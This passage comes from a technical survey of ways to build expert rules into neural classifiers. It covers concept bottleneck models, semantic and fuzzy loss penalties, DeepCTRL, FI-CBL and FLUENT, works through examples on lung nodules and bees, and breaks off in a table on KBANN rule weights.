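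CREAM's restrictions help against leakage, in which a label prediction uses information that the concepts are not supposed to carry. The clothing data had only eight concepts, too few to distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt. A classifier given the true concept values was right 60% of the time. An ordinary CBM reached 91.2%, so its concept outputs must have carried extra information about the pictures. CREAM, with no other route from picture to label, reached 57.1%. The mask between concepts and labels was enough to remove the leakage. Keeping only the mask between concepts gave 90.3% accuracy, or 67.6% with the softmax for exclusive concepts.

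Removing leakage thus lowered accuracy by over 30 percentage points. To recover this accuracy, CREAM can include a side-channel, a direct path from the picture to the label. With the side-channel, it reached 92.4%, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network. On the 200 bird species, it reached 72.9%, slightly below the ordinary CBM's 73.8%, but it predicted the concepts more accurately (86.8% against 80.9%). Training took at most about two and a half times as long as for the CBM.

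The side-channel also lets the network predict the label without using the concepts or obeying any restrictions placed on them. CREAM counters this by randomly switching off the whole channel during training, which pushes the network to rely on the concepts where it can. A score from 0 to 1 measures the concepts' share of the model's predictive power. When the score is near 0, correcting a concept has no effect on the label. In experiments on a version of the clothing data with 11 concepts, models with a higher score gained more accuracy from each correction.

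## What happens when a rule is only a penalty during training?

A soft rule leaves the network's layers unchanged and alters only the number that training tries to reduce:

total loss = task loss + w × rule violation.

The task loss compares the predictions with the recorded concepts and labels. The violation term grows as the predictions depart from the rule, and the weight w sets how heavily violations are penalised. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes this as regularisation, an extra term that steers training toward some solutions over others. After training, the loss is no longer used, and an ordinary network remains.

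Training follows the slope of the loss, but a logical rule is either true or false and has no slope. Researchers must first convert the rule into a number that changes smoothly with the network's outputs, and they have used both probability theory and fuzzy logic to do this.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, measure violation by how improbable it is that the rule holds. They treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities, add up the probabilities of all admissible states, and take the negative logarithm:

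semantic loss = −ln (sum of P(state) over all admissible states).

P(state) is a product with one factor per concept. The factor is p if the concept is present in that state and 1 − p if it is absent.

In the earlier example, the rule is "IF spiculated THEN malignant" and the scan has probabilities of 0.8 for spiculation and 0.3 for malignancy. The probabilities of the admissible states sum to 0.44, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. Conditioning, the hard method, corrects the output for this scan by dividing those probabilities by 0.44. Training with semantic loss instead adjusts the network's weights, and the output stays at 0.8 and 0.3 until those weights change.

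The loss depends only on which states the rule allows, so rewording the rule doesn't change it. A stricter rule never has a lower loss. "Spiculated IF AND ONLY IF malignant" also forbids malignancy without spicules, which has a probability of 0.06, so the loss rises to −ln 0.38 = 0.97. If the rule is just "malignant", the formula gives −ln 0.3, the ordinary classification loss for a malignant nodule.

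Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, the loss for the IF-THEN rule reaches zero only when spiculation has probability 0 or malignancy has probability 1. A network that gives both a probability of 0.3 has a loss of −ln 0.79 = 0.24, even though both probabilities could be correct without the rule ever being broken. The loss therefore pushes the network toward certainty. Researchers disagree about how much the independence assumption matters. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) traces earlier criticism to a version of semantic loss that omitted negative examples, and reports experiments in which the assumption helped learning. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) proves that models with this assumption can rarely detect that several meanings of the concepts fit the rules, so they may fail without warning on unfamiliar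 data.

### Fuzzy versions of the same rule

Fuzzy logic treats 0.8 and 0.3 as degrees of truth and replaces AND, OR and IF-THEN with arithmetic. Several formulas for IF-THEN agree when the inputs are 0 or 1 but differ in between. The table applies five of them to the nodule, where a is the truth of the antecedent (spiculated) and c is the truth of the consequent (malignant). The last two columns give the gradients, which show how fast the rule's truth changes as a or c rises.

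| Formula | Truth of "IF a THEN c" | Result | Gradient for c | Gradient for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + c, at most 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + a × c | 0.44 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Goguen | c / a, at most 1 | 0.375 | 1.25 | −0.47 |
| Kleene-Dienes | the larger of 1 − a and c | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | c if a is larger than c, otherwise 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Semantic-based regularisation (Diligenti, Gori and Saccà, 2017) adds fuzzy penalties of this kind to an ordinary training loss. The nodule is 0.5 short of full truth with the Łukasiewicz formula and 0.625 short with the Goguen formula. Logic tensor networks (Serafini and Garcez, 2016) represent each object as a list of numbers and each property, such as "is spiculated", as a function that turns the list into a degree of truth. Training then makes the whole set of rules as true as possible. A later version of logic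 tensor networks uses the Reichenbach formula. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) place both methods in a family they call differentiable fuzzy logics.

For a single IF-THEN rule between two yes-or-no concepts, the Reichenbach value equals the probability inside the semantic loss, 0.44 here. The two methods diverge when there are more rules. If an expert enters the same rule twice and the fuzzy system joins rules by multiplication, the rules' combined truth value falls to 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19, while the semantic loss does not change. Xu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tried to express "exactly one class is true" in fuzzy logic. One wording always had a truth value of 1 and the other never fell below 0.99, so the network could learn nothing from either.

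The Łukasiewicz formula also shares a weakness with the constraints head of Konstantinov and Utkin. A clause's truth value reaches 1 exactly when its inequality holds, so the earlier rules about a, b and c bring no penalty when all three probabilities are 1/2, even though the rules make a impossible. Semantic loss considers the rules together and does penalize these probabilities. Three of the eight states are admissible, each with probability 1/8, so the loss is −ln 0.375 = 0.98.

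### Satisfying the rule by missing the spicules

With the Reichenbach gradients, training can increase the rule's truth by raising malignancy, at a rate of 0.8, and by lowering spiculation, at a rate of 0.7. If training followed these gradients directly, without labels, from a spiculation of 0.8 and a malignancy of 0.3, it would end with malignancy at 1 and spiculation at 0.39. The network would be certain of cancer but would no longer report the spicules that were the reason for suspecting it. If spiculation had started at 0.6, it would have ended at 0, with malignancy at 0.64. Semantic loss follows the same path because its gradients are these two numbers divided by 0.44.

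The problem is worse because most nodules in a typical dataset are benign and many have no spicules. For a nodule with probabilities of 0.1 for spiculation and 0.05 for malignancy, the gradients are 0.1 for the consequent and −0.95 for the antecedent. The scan already nearly satisfies the rule, but its gradient still pushes the contour detector toward "no spicules", and there may be thousands of such scans.

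*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this implication bias and demonstrates it on points in four clusters, each with its own colour and shape. All blue points were circles and all circles were blue. The training set labelled only the shapes, and the network received a single rule, such as "IF blue THEN circle", as a Reichenbach penalty. The network predicted the colours correctly at first, but then stopped predicting blue altogether. In one run it also got shapes wrong, even though it had labels for them.

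However, lowering the antecedent is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) illustrates this with the rule "all ravens are black". If a network reports a raven that is not black, it may have mistaken the colour, but more probably it has mistaken another object for a raven, because most things that are not black are not ravens. The paper also tests the formulas on handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "two images of a zero show the same digit". With the Reichenbach formula, 92% of the total gradient fell on antecedents, and 99% of that pointed in the right direction. Accuracy was 96.9% with Reichenbach, 97.0% with Łukasiewicz, 94.0% with Goguen and 90.6% with Gödel, which never lowers an antecedent. Without rules, it was 95.0%.

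A network can satisfy an if-then rule by failing to detect the rule's antecedent, the "if" condition. Digits are a mild test of this danger because all ten are common and the network had labelled examples of each. The danger is greater for a rare finding with few labels. Labelling the antecedent protects against it most directly, because the task loss then penalises a detector that misses the antecedent.

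He and colleagues proposed ignoring cases whose violation is below a threshold, or squaring the violation so that small values count for less. They tested this on photographs of ten kinds of object arranged as addition sums, with one labelled photograph per kind. The ordinary fuzzy penalty gave 19% accuracy, semantic loss 68%, and their versions up to 86%. On a task with 100 classes in 20 larger groups and ten labels per class, the rules made little difference. Accuracy was 45.2% without them, 44.5% with the fuzzy penalty, 43.1% with semantic loss and 45.6% with the best new version. Rewriting IF-THEN as IF AND ONLY IF would also stop a network from satisfying a rule just by denying its IF part, but He and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy when the rule set was incomplete, because the rewritten rules were then partly false.

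### A low penalty does not bind the next case

Suppose the average violation over 1,000 training scans is 0.01. The network might break the rule slightly on every scan, or completely on ten and not at all on the rest. Even an average of zero would show only that the network obeys the rule on those 1,000 scans. Nothing in the network checks whether its output obeys the rule for the next patient, whose scan may come from a different machine.

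In Xu and colleagues' 2017 experiments on shortest paths and sushi rankings, networks without constraints rarely gave a valid answer. Adding semantic loss greatly increased the share of test answers that obeyed the rules, to 69.9% for the paths and 55.3% for the rankings. The share of completely correct answers also rose greatly, to 28.5% and 13.6%. But nearly a third of the paths and almost half of the rankings were still invalid.

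Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, measured how often a network's predictions obeyed a rule on new data. The network predicted the next position and speed of a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can only fall. They chose w so that more than 90% of predictions on a validation set obeyed this rule, but on the test set 71.6% did. The rule is a law of physics with no exceptions, so every violation was an error by the network.

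A larger w would increase compliance but usually make the model worse in other ways. In *Pinet* (2025), which concerns numerical limits in control problems, large weights enforced the limits but made the solutions worse, while small weights did not enforce them.

### What a soft rule offers in return

A soft rule can tolerate exceptions. Of the 94 spiculated nodules in the study by Deng and colleagues, 62 were malignant. Suppose a network is certain about the spicules and has no other way to tell these nodules apart. Without a rule, its best estimate of malignancy is 62/94, or 66%. With spiculation at 1, the semantic loss becomes −ln P(malignant), exactly the loss for a nodule labelled malignant. The penalty therefore acts like w additional malignant nodules for every real spiculated one, and the best estimate becomes

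(62 + 94w) / (94 + 94w).

The estimate is 69% with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 83% with a weight of 1, while a hard rule would force it to 100%. The soft rule distorts the estimate less, but still makes it too high and doesn't show which nodules are the exceptions.

Soft rules also need no additional step when the model judges a new case. Fuzzy penalties add little computation during training, because each rule takes only a few operations. Semantic loss adds more, because it requires the same sum over admissible states as conditioning. In He and colleagues' experiments, semantic loss took about three times as much computation as their own method.

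The penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so it can also train the network on unlabelled images. With 100 labelled digits and thousands of unlabelled ones, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% by adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. When all the images were labelled, the rule made no significant difference. A softmax layer enforces the same rule by design, so it never produces a violation to learn from on unlabelled images.

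### Changing a rule's strength after training

With an ordinary penalty, developers must choose w before training and retrain the network to change it. Seo and colleagues designed DeepCTRL to avoid this. It has two encoders, one for the data and one for the rule, and a later part of the network combines their outputs into a prediction. A number α between 0 and 1 multiplies the rule encoder's output, and 1 − α multiplies the data encoder's. The same number weights the loss:

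loss = α × rule violation + ρ × (1 − α) × task loss.

Here ρ is the ratio of the rule loss to the task loss at the start of training, which keeps either loss from dominating the other. During training, α is sampled at random, mostly close to 0 or 1, so that the network learns both extremes. Afterwards, the user can set α for any prediction without retraining.

On the pendulum task, DeepCTRL with α above 0.6 reached over 90% compliance on the validation set and 80.2% on the test set. That is better than the fixed penalty's 71.6%, but DeepCTRL is still a soft method and does not guarantee compliance at any setting.

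The medical experiment used 70,000 patient records, half of them from people with cardiovascular disease. The rule was that higher systolic blood pressure should mean a higher predicted risk. Seo and colleagues ran each record through the network twice, the second time with the pressure raised by up to 10%, and penalised any fall in the predicted risk. They then divided patients into "usual" ones, who had both the disease and a pressure of at least 129.5 or had neither, and "unusual" ones, who had only one of the two.

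Only 30% of the patients in the training population were usual. On new patients from that population, the model did worse the more it relied on the rule, and a network trained without the rule did better at every setting. In a second population, 77% were usual, and the error fell steadily as α rose to 1. In a third, 40% were usual, and the best α was about 0.5. A sales forecasting test, which used the rule that higher prices reduce sales, gave a similar pattern. The best α was 0.45 for the goods used in training, 0.3 for a group that included goods with a weaker link between price and sales, and 0 for goods whose sales rose with their price.

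The best setting of α indicates how well a rule fits a population. But Seo and colleagues used the diagnoses both to form the patient groups and to measure the error, so a hospital with a new population would need some diagnosed cases of its own to choose α this way. The experiments used tables and time series, with rules about recorded inputs and final outputs, so they did not test whether the method works when a network must first learn the concepts from images.

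### Recent comparisons of hard and soft rules

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran semantic loss and Ahmed and colleagues' semantic probabilistic layer on the same 18 tasks. The table shows five of them. "Obeys" is the share of test outputs that follow the rules, which is always 100% for the hard layer.

| Task | Obeys, no rule | Obeys, soft rule | F1, no rule | F1, soft rule | F1, hard rule |
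|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Warcraft map | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ROAD-R traffic scenes | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Compliance under the soft rule varied widely, and a network could learn to fill in most of a sudoku correctly while breaking its rules 77% of the time. Neither approach was consistently more accurate. Across the 18 tasks, the hard layer had the higher F1 on seven, the soft rule had the higher F1 on four, and they tied to two decimal places on the other seven. Several of the differences were only 0.01 or 0.02. Guaranteeing compliance therefore did not always reduce accuracy, but it did so substantially on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

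Training with a penalty also fails to guarantee compliance with numerical constraints. In *CAffNet* (2026), a network trained with soft constraints still broke them near certain inputs, while the hard design satisfied them all. However, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) note in *HardNet++* that many hard designs rely on a practical way to move any output to a nearby permitted one, which complicated constraints may not allow.

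Bortolotti and colleagues also tested incorrect rules, using formulas that language models had written from descriptions. Rules that allowed too much did little harm with either method, but rules that forbade valid answers did more. An expert rule with exceptions also forbids some valid answers. On a puzzle with coloured shapes, a formula that admitted only 2% of the valid combinations reduced the hard layer's F1 from 0.81 to 0.70 and the soft rule's from 0.80 to 0.75.

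*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) credits soft rules with being able to find a reasonable compromise when data and knowledge conflict. Bortolotti and colleagues found that the compromise may satisfy neither. On the same puzzle, the network trained with the faulty soft rule obeyed the true rules in 42% of cases, compared with 66% for a network trained without a rule. In another task, a formula that allowed only one combination of concepts reduced F1 from 0.57 to 0.16. Unlike the hard layer, the soft method could at least be trained with that formula.

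## How can rules be applied when a new case is judged?

Rules can also be applied after training, when a new image arrives. In FI-CBL, by Utkin and colleagues, a rule changes the probabilities used to make the diagnosis. FLUENT, by Mirhaji and colleagues, leaves the diagnosis unchanged and searches for the expert rule that best fits the evidence.

### Estimating concepts by counting patches

FI-CBL (frequentist inference concept-based learning) extends a method from pathology. In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return after surgery. They cut slide images of about ten billion pixels each into patches and trained autoencoders, networks that compress a patch into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the patch from that list. This training needs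 no labels. They then grouped similar patches into 100 clusters and predicted recurrence from the number of patches in each cluster.

A pathologist looked at typical patches from the clusters and, in some, recognised patterns from the Gleason score, the standard grading system for prostate cancer. Other clusters showed features of noncancerous tissue that pathologists do not usually grade. Given one patient whose cancer returned within a year and one whose cancer did not, the clusters ranked the first as higher risk 82% of the time, the Gleason score 74%, and the two together 84%. On 95 patients from two other hospitals, the best figures were 85%, 72% and 88%, although the margins of error overlapped.

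Yamamoto and colleagues needed a pathologist to interpret the clusters afterwards. FI-CBL instead links clusters to concepts through the concept labels that people have given to whole training images. It has five steps:

1. Cut every training image into patches.
2. Use an autoencoder to turn each patch into an embedding, its short list of numbers.
3. Group similar embeddings into clusters.
4. For each concept value, count how many patches from images with that value fall into each cluster.
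5. For a new image, find the clusters its patches belong to, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each concept value and of the label.

The made-up set of ten nodules can illustrate the last two steps. Six of the nodules are malignant, so the prior probability of malignancy, before anyone looks at the new scan, is 0.6. Suppose each scan gives ten patches, and one cluster contains 12 of the 60 patches from malignant scans and 2 of the 40 from benign scans. The likelihood of this cluster is then 12/60 = 0.20 for a malignant scan and 2/40 = 0.05 for a benign one. If a new scan has one patch in this cluster, Bayes' rule gives

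(0.6 × 0.20) / (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.12/0.14 = 0.857.

Nobody has to mark where the tumour or its edge appears in a scan. A patch of ordinary lung from a malignant scan is labelled "malignant", but similar patches also come from benign scans. If half of the malignant patches and half of the benign patches fall into the "ordinary lung" cluster, that cluster is equally likely under both labels, so finding a patch in it does not change the probability of malignancy.

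However, neighbouring patches often show the same thing. If a second patch falls into the first cluster and the calculation treats it as independent evidence, the probability of malignancy rises from 0.857 to 0.96, even though the patch may just show more of the same edge.

### Updating the prior with a rule

Utkin and colleagues give the example rule "IF contour is grainy THEN malignant". In their table, two of the four grainy nodules are malignant and two are benign, so the rule contradicts two of the ten training cases.

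The new prior should be the probability of malignancy given that the rule is true. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(malignant | rule) = P(rule | malignant) × P(malignant) / P(rule).

All six malignant nodules satisfy the rule, so P(rule | malignant) = 1. Of the four benign nodules, only the two smooth ones satisfy it, so P(rule | benign) = 0.5. This gives P(malignant | rule) = 0.75. Counting gives the same answer, because removing the two grainy benign nodules leaves eight, of which six are malignant.

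The paper gets 0.818 instead. Its formula uses the joint probability P(rule AND malignant), which is 0.6, in place of the conditional probability P(rule | malignant), which is 1. For benign nodules, it likewise uses 0.2 in place of 0.5.

| Calculation | Malignant | Benign | New prior of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |
| Utkin and colleagues | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.36/0.44 = 0.818 |

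The joint probability already includes the prior, so the paper's formula counts the prior twice. For example, a rule that is always true, such as "IF grainy THEN grainy", carries no information and should leave the prior at 0.6, but the formula gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692.

The error biases the result towards the more common label. In a population where 5% of nodules are malignant, the same empty rule would reduce the probability of malignancy to 0.3%. The error disappears if the two labels are equally common, and it is easy to fix by using the conditional probabilities.

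Even the correct calculation discards the two grainy benign nodules, although they may be real exceptions to the rule.

### Updating the clusters as well

The rule also affects what each cluster says about the diagnosis, so Utkin and colleagues update the cluster likelihoods along with the prior. The patch example shows why both updates matter. With exact conditioning, the patches from the two grainy benign scans drop out, and 20 benign patches remain instead of 40. The effect depends on where the cluster's two benign patches came from:

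| Source of the two benign patches | New benign likelihood | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| both from smooth nodules | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0.857 |
| one from each kind | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.923 |
| both from grainy nodules | 0/20 = 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the rule does not change the final probability. It raises the prior but makes the cluster weaker evidence of malignancy, and the two changes cancel. Updating only the prior would give 0.923 in every row. The last row shows a danger of small samples, since cancer would be diagnosed with certainty based on the absence of one kind of patch among only 20.

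The rule enters only through these counts. An expert can therefore change a rule without retraining the autoencoder or forming new clusters.

### How FI-CBL performed

Utkin and colleagues compared FI-CBL with a CBM, using between 500 and 5,000 training images. On images of four handwritten digits each, FI-CBL did better with small training sets, and the CBM caught up at about 5,000 images. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the CBM caught up at about 4,000. On single handwritten digits, the CBM was mostly ahead.

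These results suggest that counting can be useful when labelled images are scarce. A CBM must use the labels to learn which visual features matter, while FI-CBL forms its clusters without labels and uses the labels only for counting. The results on single digits show that this advantage does not always hold. One possible reason is that a patch of a single digit may show only a short stroke, which many digits share.

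Utkin and colleagues inverted training labels in the cases where a rule applied, then tested three rules, each stronger than the one before. This design favours the rules, because the wrong labels are the ones a rule can detect. In exact conditioning, the rule would remove the corrupted cases that break it. A gain here shows that a correct rule can protect the model from errors of that kind. It doesn't show what would happen if the errors were spread across all images, or if the labels were right and the rule had exceptions.

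### Choosing a rule to accompany a prediction

FLUENT starts with a trained image classifier, a yes-or-no detector for each concept, and a set of rules, each of which belongs to one class. Mirhaji and colleagues run the classifier and the detectors on labelled images and count their mistakes, such as when the classifier labels a malignant nodule benign or a detector detects spicules that are not there. They get the prevalence of each concept from another sample.

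For a new image, FLUENT scores each rule by how well the rule accounts for the predictions:

score of rule = P(predicted label | rule's class) × S.

S is a sum over all combinations of the rule's concepts that satisfy the rule. Each combination contributes a product with one factor per concept:

P(predicted value | true value) × P(true value).

FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score. Its confidence in that rule is the rule's score divided by the sum of all the rules' scores.

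Suppose there are only two rules, "spiculated, therefore malignant" and "not spiculated, therefore benign". The classifier predicts "benign", but the detector reports spicules. All the error rates here are invented:

| Rule | Chance of the label "benign" | Chance that the detector reports spicules | Prevalence | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spiculated, malignant | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.57 |
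| not spiculated, benign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.054 | 0.43 |

The detected spicules outweigh the predicted label, so FLUENT selects the rule for malignancy. The user still sees the classifier's prediction, "benign", next to a rule that implies "malignant", with a confidence of 0.57.

The choice of rule depends on the measured error rates. If the classifier labeled 10% of malignant nodules benign instead of 20%, the first score would fall to 0.036 and the rule for benign nodules would be chosen instead. Using error rates from one hospital may therefore lead to the wrong choice of rules at another.

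### What the score assumes

Mirhaji and colleagues assume that exactly one rule holds for every image. This makes the rules stronger than ordinary IF-THEN rules, because a case then belongs to a class if and only if one of that class's rules holds. In the two-rule example, a spiculated benign nodule would violate the assumption.

The assumption can also fail for the bees in the paper's own test. Its three rules are:

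- **Bumble bee:** fuzzy body AND NOT dense hair on the hind legs.
- **Hairy leg bee:** fuzzy body AND dense hair on the hind legs.
- **Green metallic sweat bee:** green head and thorax AND pollen on the hind legs AND NOT fuzzy body AND NOT dense hair on the hind legs.

These rules cover only 9 of the 16 possible combinations of the four concepts. A sweat bee that has not yet gathered pollen satisfies none of the rules. FLUENT would still select a rule, and the confidences would still sum to 1, because it cannot report that no rule fits.

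The score also assumes that the predictors make their mistakes independently. But the classifier and all the detectors use the same backbone, the large pretrained network that turns the image into features, so a blurred photograph may mislead several of them at once. FLUENT would count those related errors as separate pieces of evidence.

### Why the confidence is not the probability that a rule holds

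FLUENT scores each rule using only the detectors for the concepts that the rule mentions, so the bumble bee rule is scored on two detectors and the sweat bee rule on four. A full posterior probability would compare all the rules on the same evidence. Mirhaji and colleagues derive this posterior in an appendix but use the simpler score in their experiments. They warn that the simpler score can favour shorter rules. If every detector did no better than a coin toss, each extra concept would halve a rule's score without any evidence against the rule.

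The score is also distorted because it multiplies the concepts' separate prevalences as if the concepts occurred independently. In the bee data, a third of the images show a green head, a third show pollen, a third show dense hair and two thirds show a fuzzy body. The product is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2.5%, for the sweat bee rule and 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, for the bumble bee rule, although each kind of bee makes up about a third of the images.

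An invented photograph shows how much these choices can matter. The classifier correctly labels a sweat bee. The detectors correctly report a green head, pollen and no dense hair, but one wrongly reports a fuzzy body. Suppose that each detector is right 95% of the time and so is the classifier, whose errors are split evenly between the other two kinds of bee. Three calculations give very different results:

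| Calculation | Sweat bee | Bumble bee | Hairy leg bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT's score | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Full posterior, with independent concepts | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| All predictions, with the actual mix of bees | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

The last row assumes that every bee of a kind has the same concepts, as the benchmark defines them. One wrong detector makes FLUENT choose the bumble bee rule with high confidence, even though the other four predictions point to a sweat bee. Including the omitted detectors removes much of this confidence. Using the actual mix of bees corrects the choice.

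### How well FLUENT recovered the rules

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 backbones on two datasets. One consisted of synthetic images of abstract patterns in three classes. Each class had two rules, and each rule mentioned 8 of the 16 concepts. The other dataset consisted of photographs of the three kinds of bee. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the classifier's label was correct, followed by the same percentage for the selected rule and for the label implied by that rule. The last two figures are the same for bees because each kind of bee has only one rule. Names in brackets show how a network was pretrained.

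| Backbone | Synthetic: classifier | Synthetic: rule | Synthetic: rule's label | Bees: classifier | Bees: rule and its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (FCMAE only) | 94.7 | 54.0 | 94.0 | 63.3 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 67.3 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 39.0 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 (A1h) | 51.0 | 67.7 | 77.7 | 87.0 | 66.7 |
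| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 84.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 97.7 | 75.0 | 97.7 | 81.5 | 66.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP 2) | 99.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 99.3 | 91.3 | 99.7 | 80.8 | 63.2 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-1k) | 99.0 | 90.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 82.2 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 99.0 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
| SwinV2-S | 99.3 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 83.5 |

On the synthetic images, the rules helped most where the classifier was inaccurate. The three ResNet classifiers had accuracies not far above the 33% expected from guessing, but their concept detectors were right 74 to 87% of the time. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised label accuracy by 27 to 46 percentage points. The other nine classifiers were already at least 94% accurate, and the rules changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

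A good classifier was not enough to find the right rule. ConvNeXt V2-L, pretrained only with FCMAE, labelled 94.7% of the synthetic images correctly, but its concept detectors were right only 56.9% of the time, and FLUENT found the right rule for 54.0% of the images. Guessing between the two rules for a known class would be right about half the time. Increasing the training examples for each concept from 100 positive and 100 negative to 500 of each improved rule recovery for all 12 backbones. For the torchvision ResNet-50, it nearly doubled, from 35.3% to 69.7%.

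Rule recovery can be sensitive to small changes in the prevalence estimates. When Mirhaji and colleagues estimated prevalence from 20% of the training data instead of 10%, no estimate changed by more than 0.012, but rule recovery for the same backbone fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. The change made little difference for most of the other backbones.

On the bee photographs, the rule's label was less accurate than the classifier's for every backbone, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, the classifier was right on 598 of 600 photographs. On 83 of the 600, FLUENT selected a rule for a different kind of bee than the classifier had chosen, and the classifier was right each time. Yet FLUENT's average confidence with this backbone was 0.967. Some errors probably came from hidden or missing features, since the detectors' accuracy was measured on selected example images and not on these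 field photographs. Others may have come from the low weight the score gives the sweat bee rule.

The bee results are also weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. All 600 test photographs were among the images used to estimate the classifier's error rates. Nobody had checked which concepts were visible in each photograph, so the rule for the correct kind of bee was counted as the right one. For a photograph of a sweat bee without pollen, FLUENT would be scored as correct even if it selected a sweat bee rule that requires pollen.

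### Justifying a prediction is not explaining its cause

Hendricks, Akata and Rohrbach (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes how a model reached its output, for instance by naming a filter in the network that responded strongly to a photograph of a Western Grebe. A justification describes visible evidence that is consistent with the output, such as the bird's red eyes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) similarly defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

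FLUENT uses rules to justify the classifier's labels. The classifier uses the same image features as the concept detectors, but it does not receive their results or the rules. If a person corrected "pollen" from present to absent, FLUENT might select a different rule, but the classifier's label would stay the same. The user could see the same rule whether the classifier recognised the bee by its colour or by the flowers in the background.

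FLUENT's pictures do not fill this gap. To illustrate a concept, FLUENT blacks out one square of the image at a time and highlights the square whose removal gives the lowest score from the concept detector. The highlight shows which part of the image mattered to the detector, but the classifier may have relied on another part. Some square always gives the lowest score, so a highlight appears even if the concept is absent.

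In practice, a classifier may use irrelevant features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looked for the concepts behind the decisions of several image models and had a language model judge whether each concept was relevant. Many of the explanations mixed relevant concepts with spurious ones. An expert would not write a rule that identifies a bee by the flowers behind it, so a system that can choose only from expert rules cannot show that a classifier relies on the flowers.

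A justification can still be what the user needs. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) notes that justifications may be clearer to people unfamiliar with neural networks, and gives the example of recognising skiing from a snowy hill and a person wearing skis. A student learning to identify a sweat bee needs the features that define one, whether or not the classifier used them. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know how it reached its diagnosis, because a correct rule next to a correct diagnosis could hide a method that will fail on the next patient.

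Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and different indirect tests can disagree. A record of every step of the computation would be faithful, but *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that it would be too long and obscure to be useful except on the simplest problems.

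Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that lets a user trace how much each concept contributed to the score for a class. The model learns these concepts itself, so they may not match the terms in an expert's rules.

FI-CBL uses the experts' own terms and calculates the diagnosis directly from counts and probabilities, so a doctor can follow the calculation from the patches to the result, including the effect of a rule. The meaning of the clusters is less certain. If most of the grainy nodules in the training set came from one scanner, a cluster associated with "grainy" might contain patches with that scanner's image noise, and the rule about grainy nodules would then apply to the wrong scans.

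## Can data refine or supply the rules?

The rules discussed so far were written by people and stayed fixed. Training can also revise an expert's rules, or learn rules from labelled cases alone. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that revises existing rules. It translates a set of roughly correct rules into a neural network that initially gives the same answers as the rules, and ordinary training on examples then corrects the network.

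### Rules as starting weights

Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, subtracts a number called the bias, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − bias)).

For an AND rule, KBANN gives every required condition a weight of ω and every negated condition a weight of −ω. It sets the bias to (P − ½) × ω, where P is the number of required conditions. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. The rule "IF spiculated AND necrosis THEN malignant" has two required conditions, so its bias is 6:

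| Spiculated | Necrosis | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Output for "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
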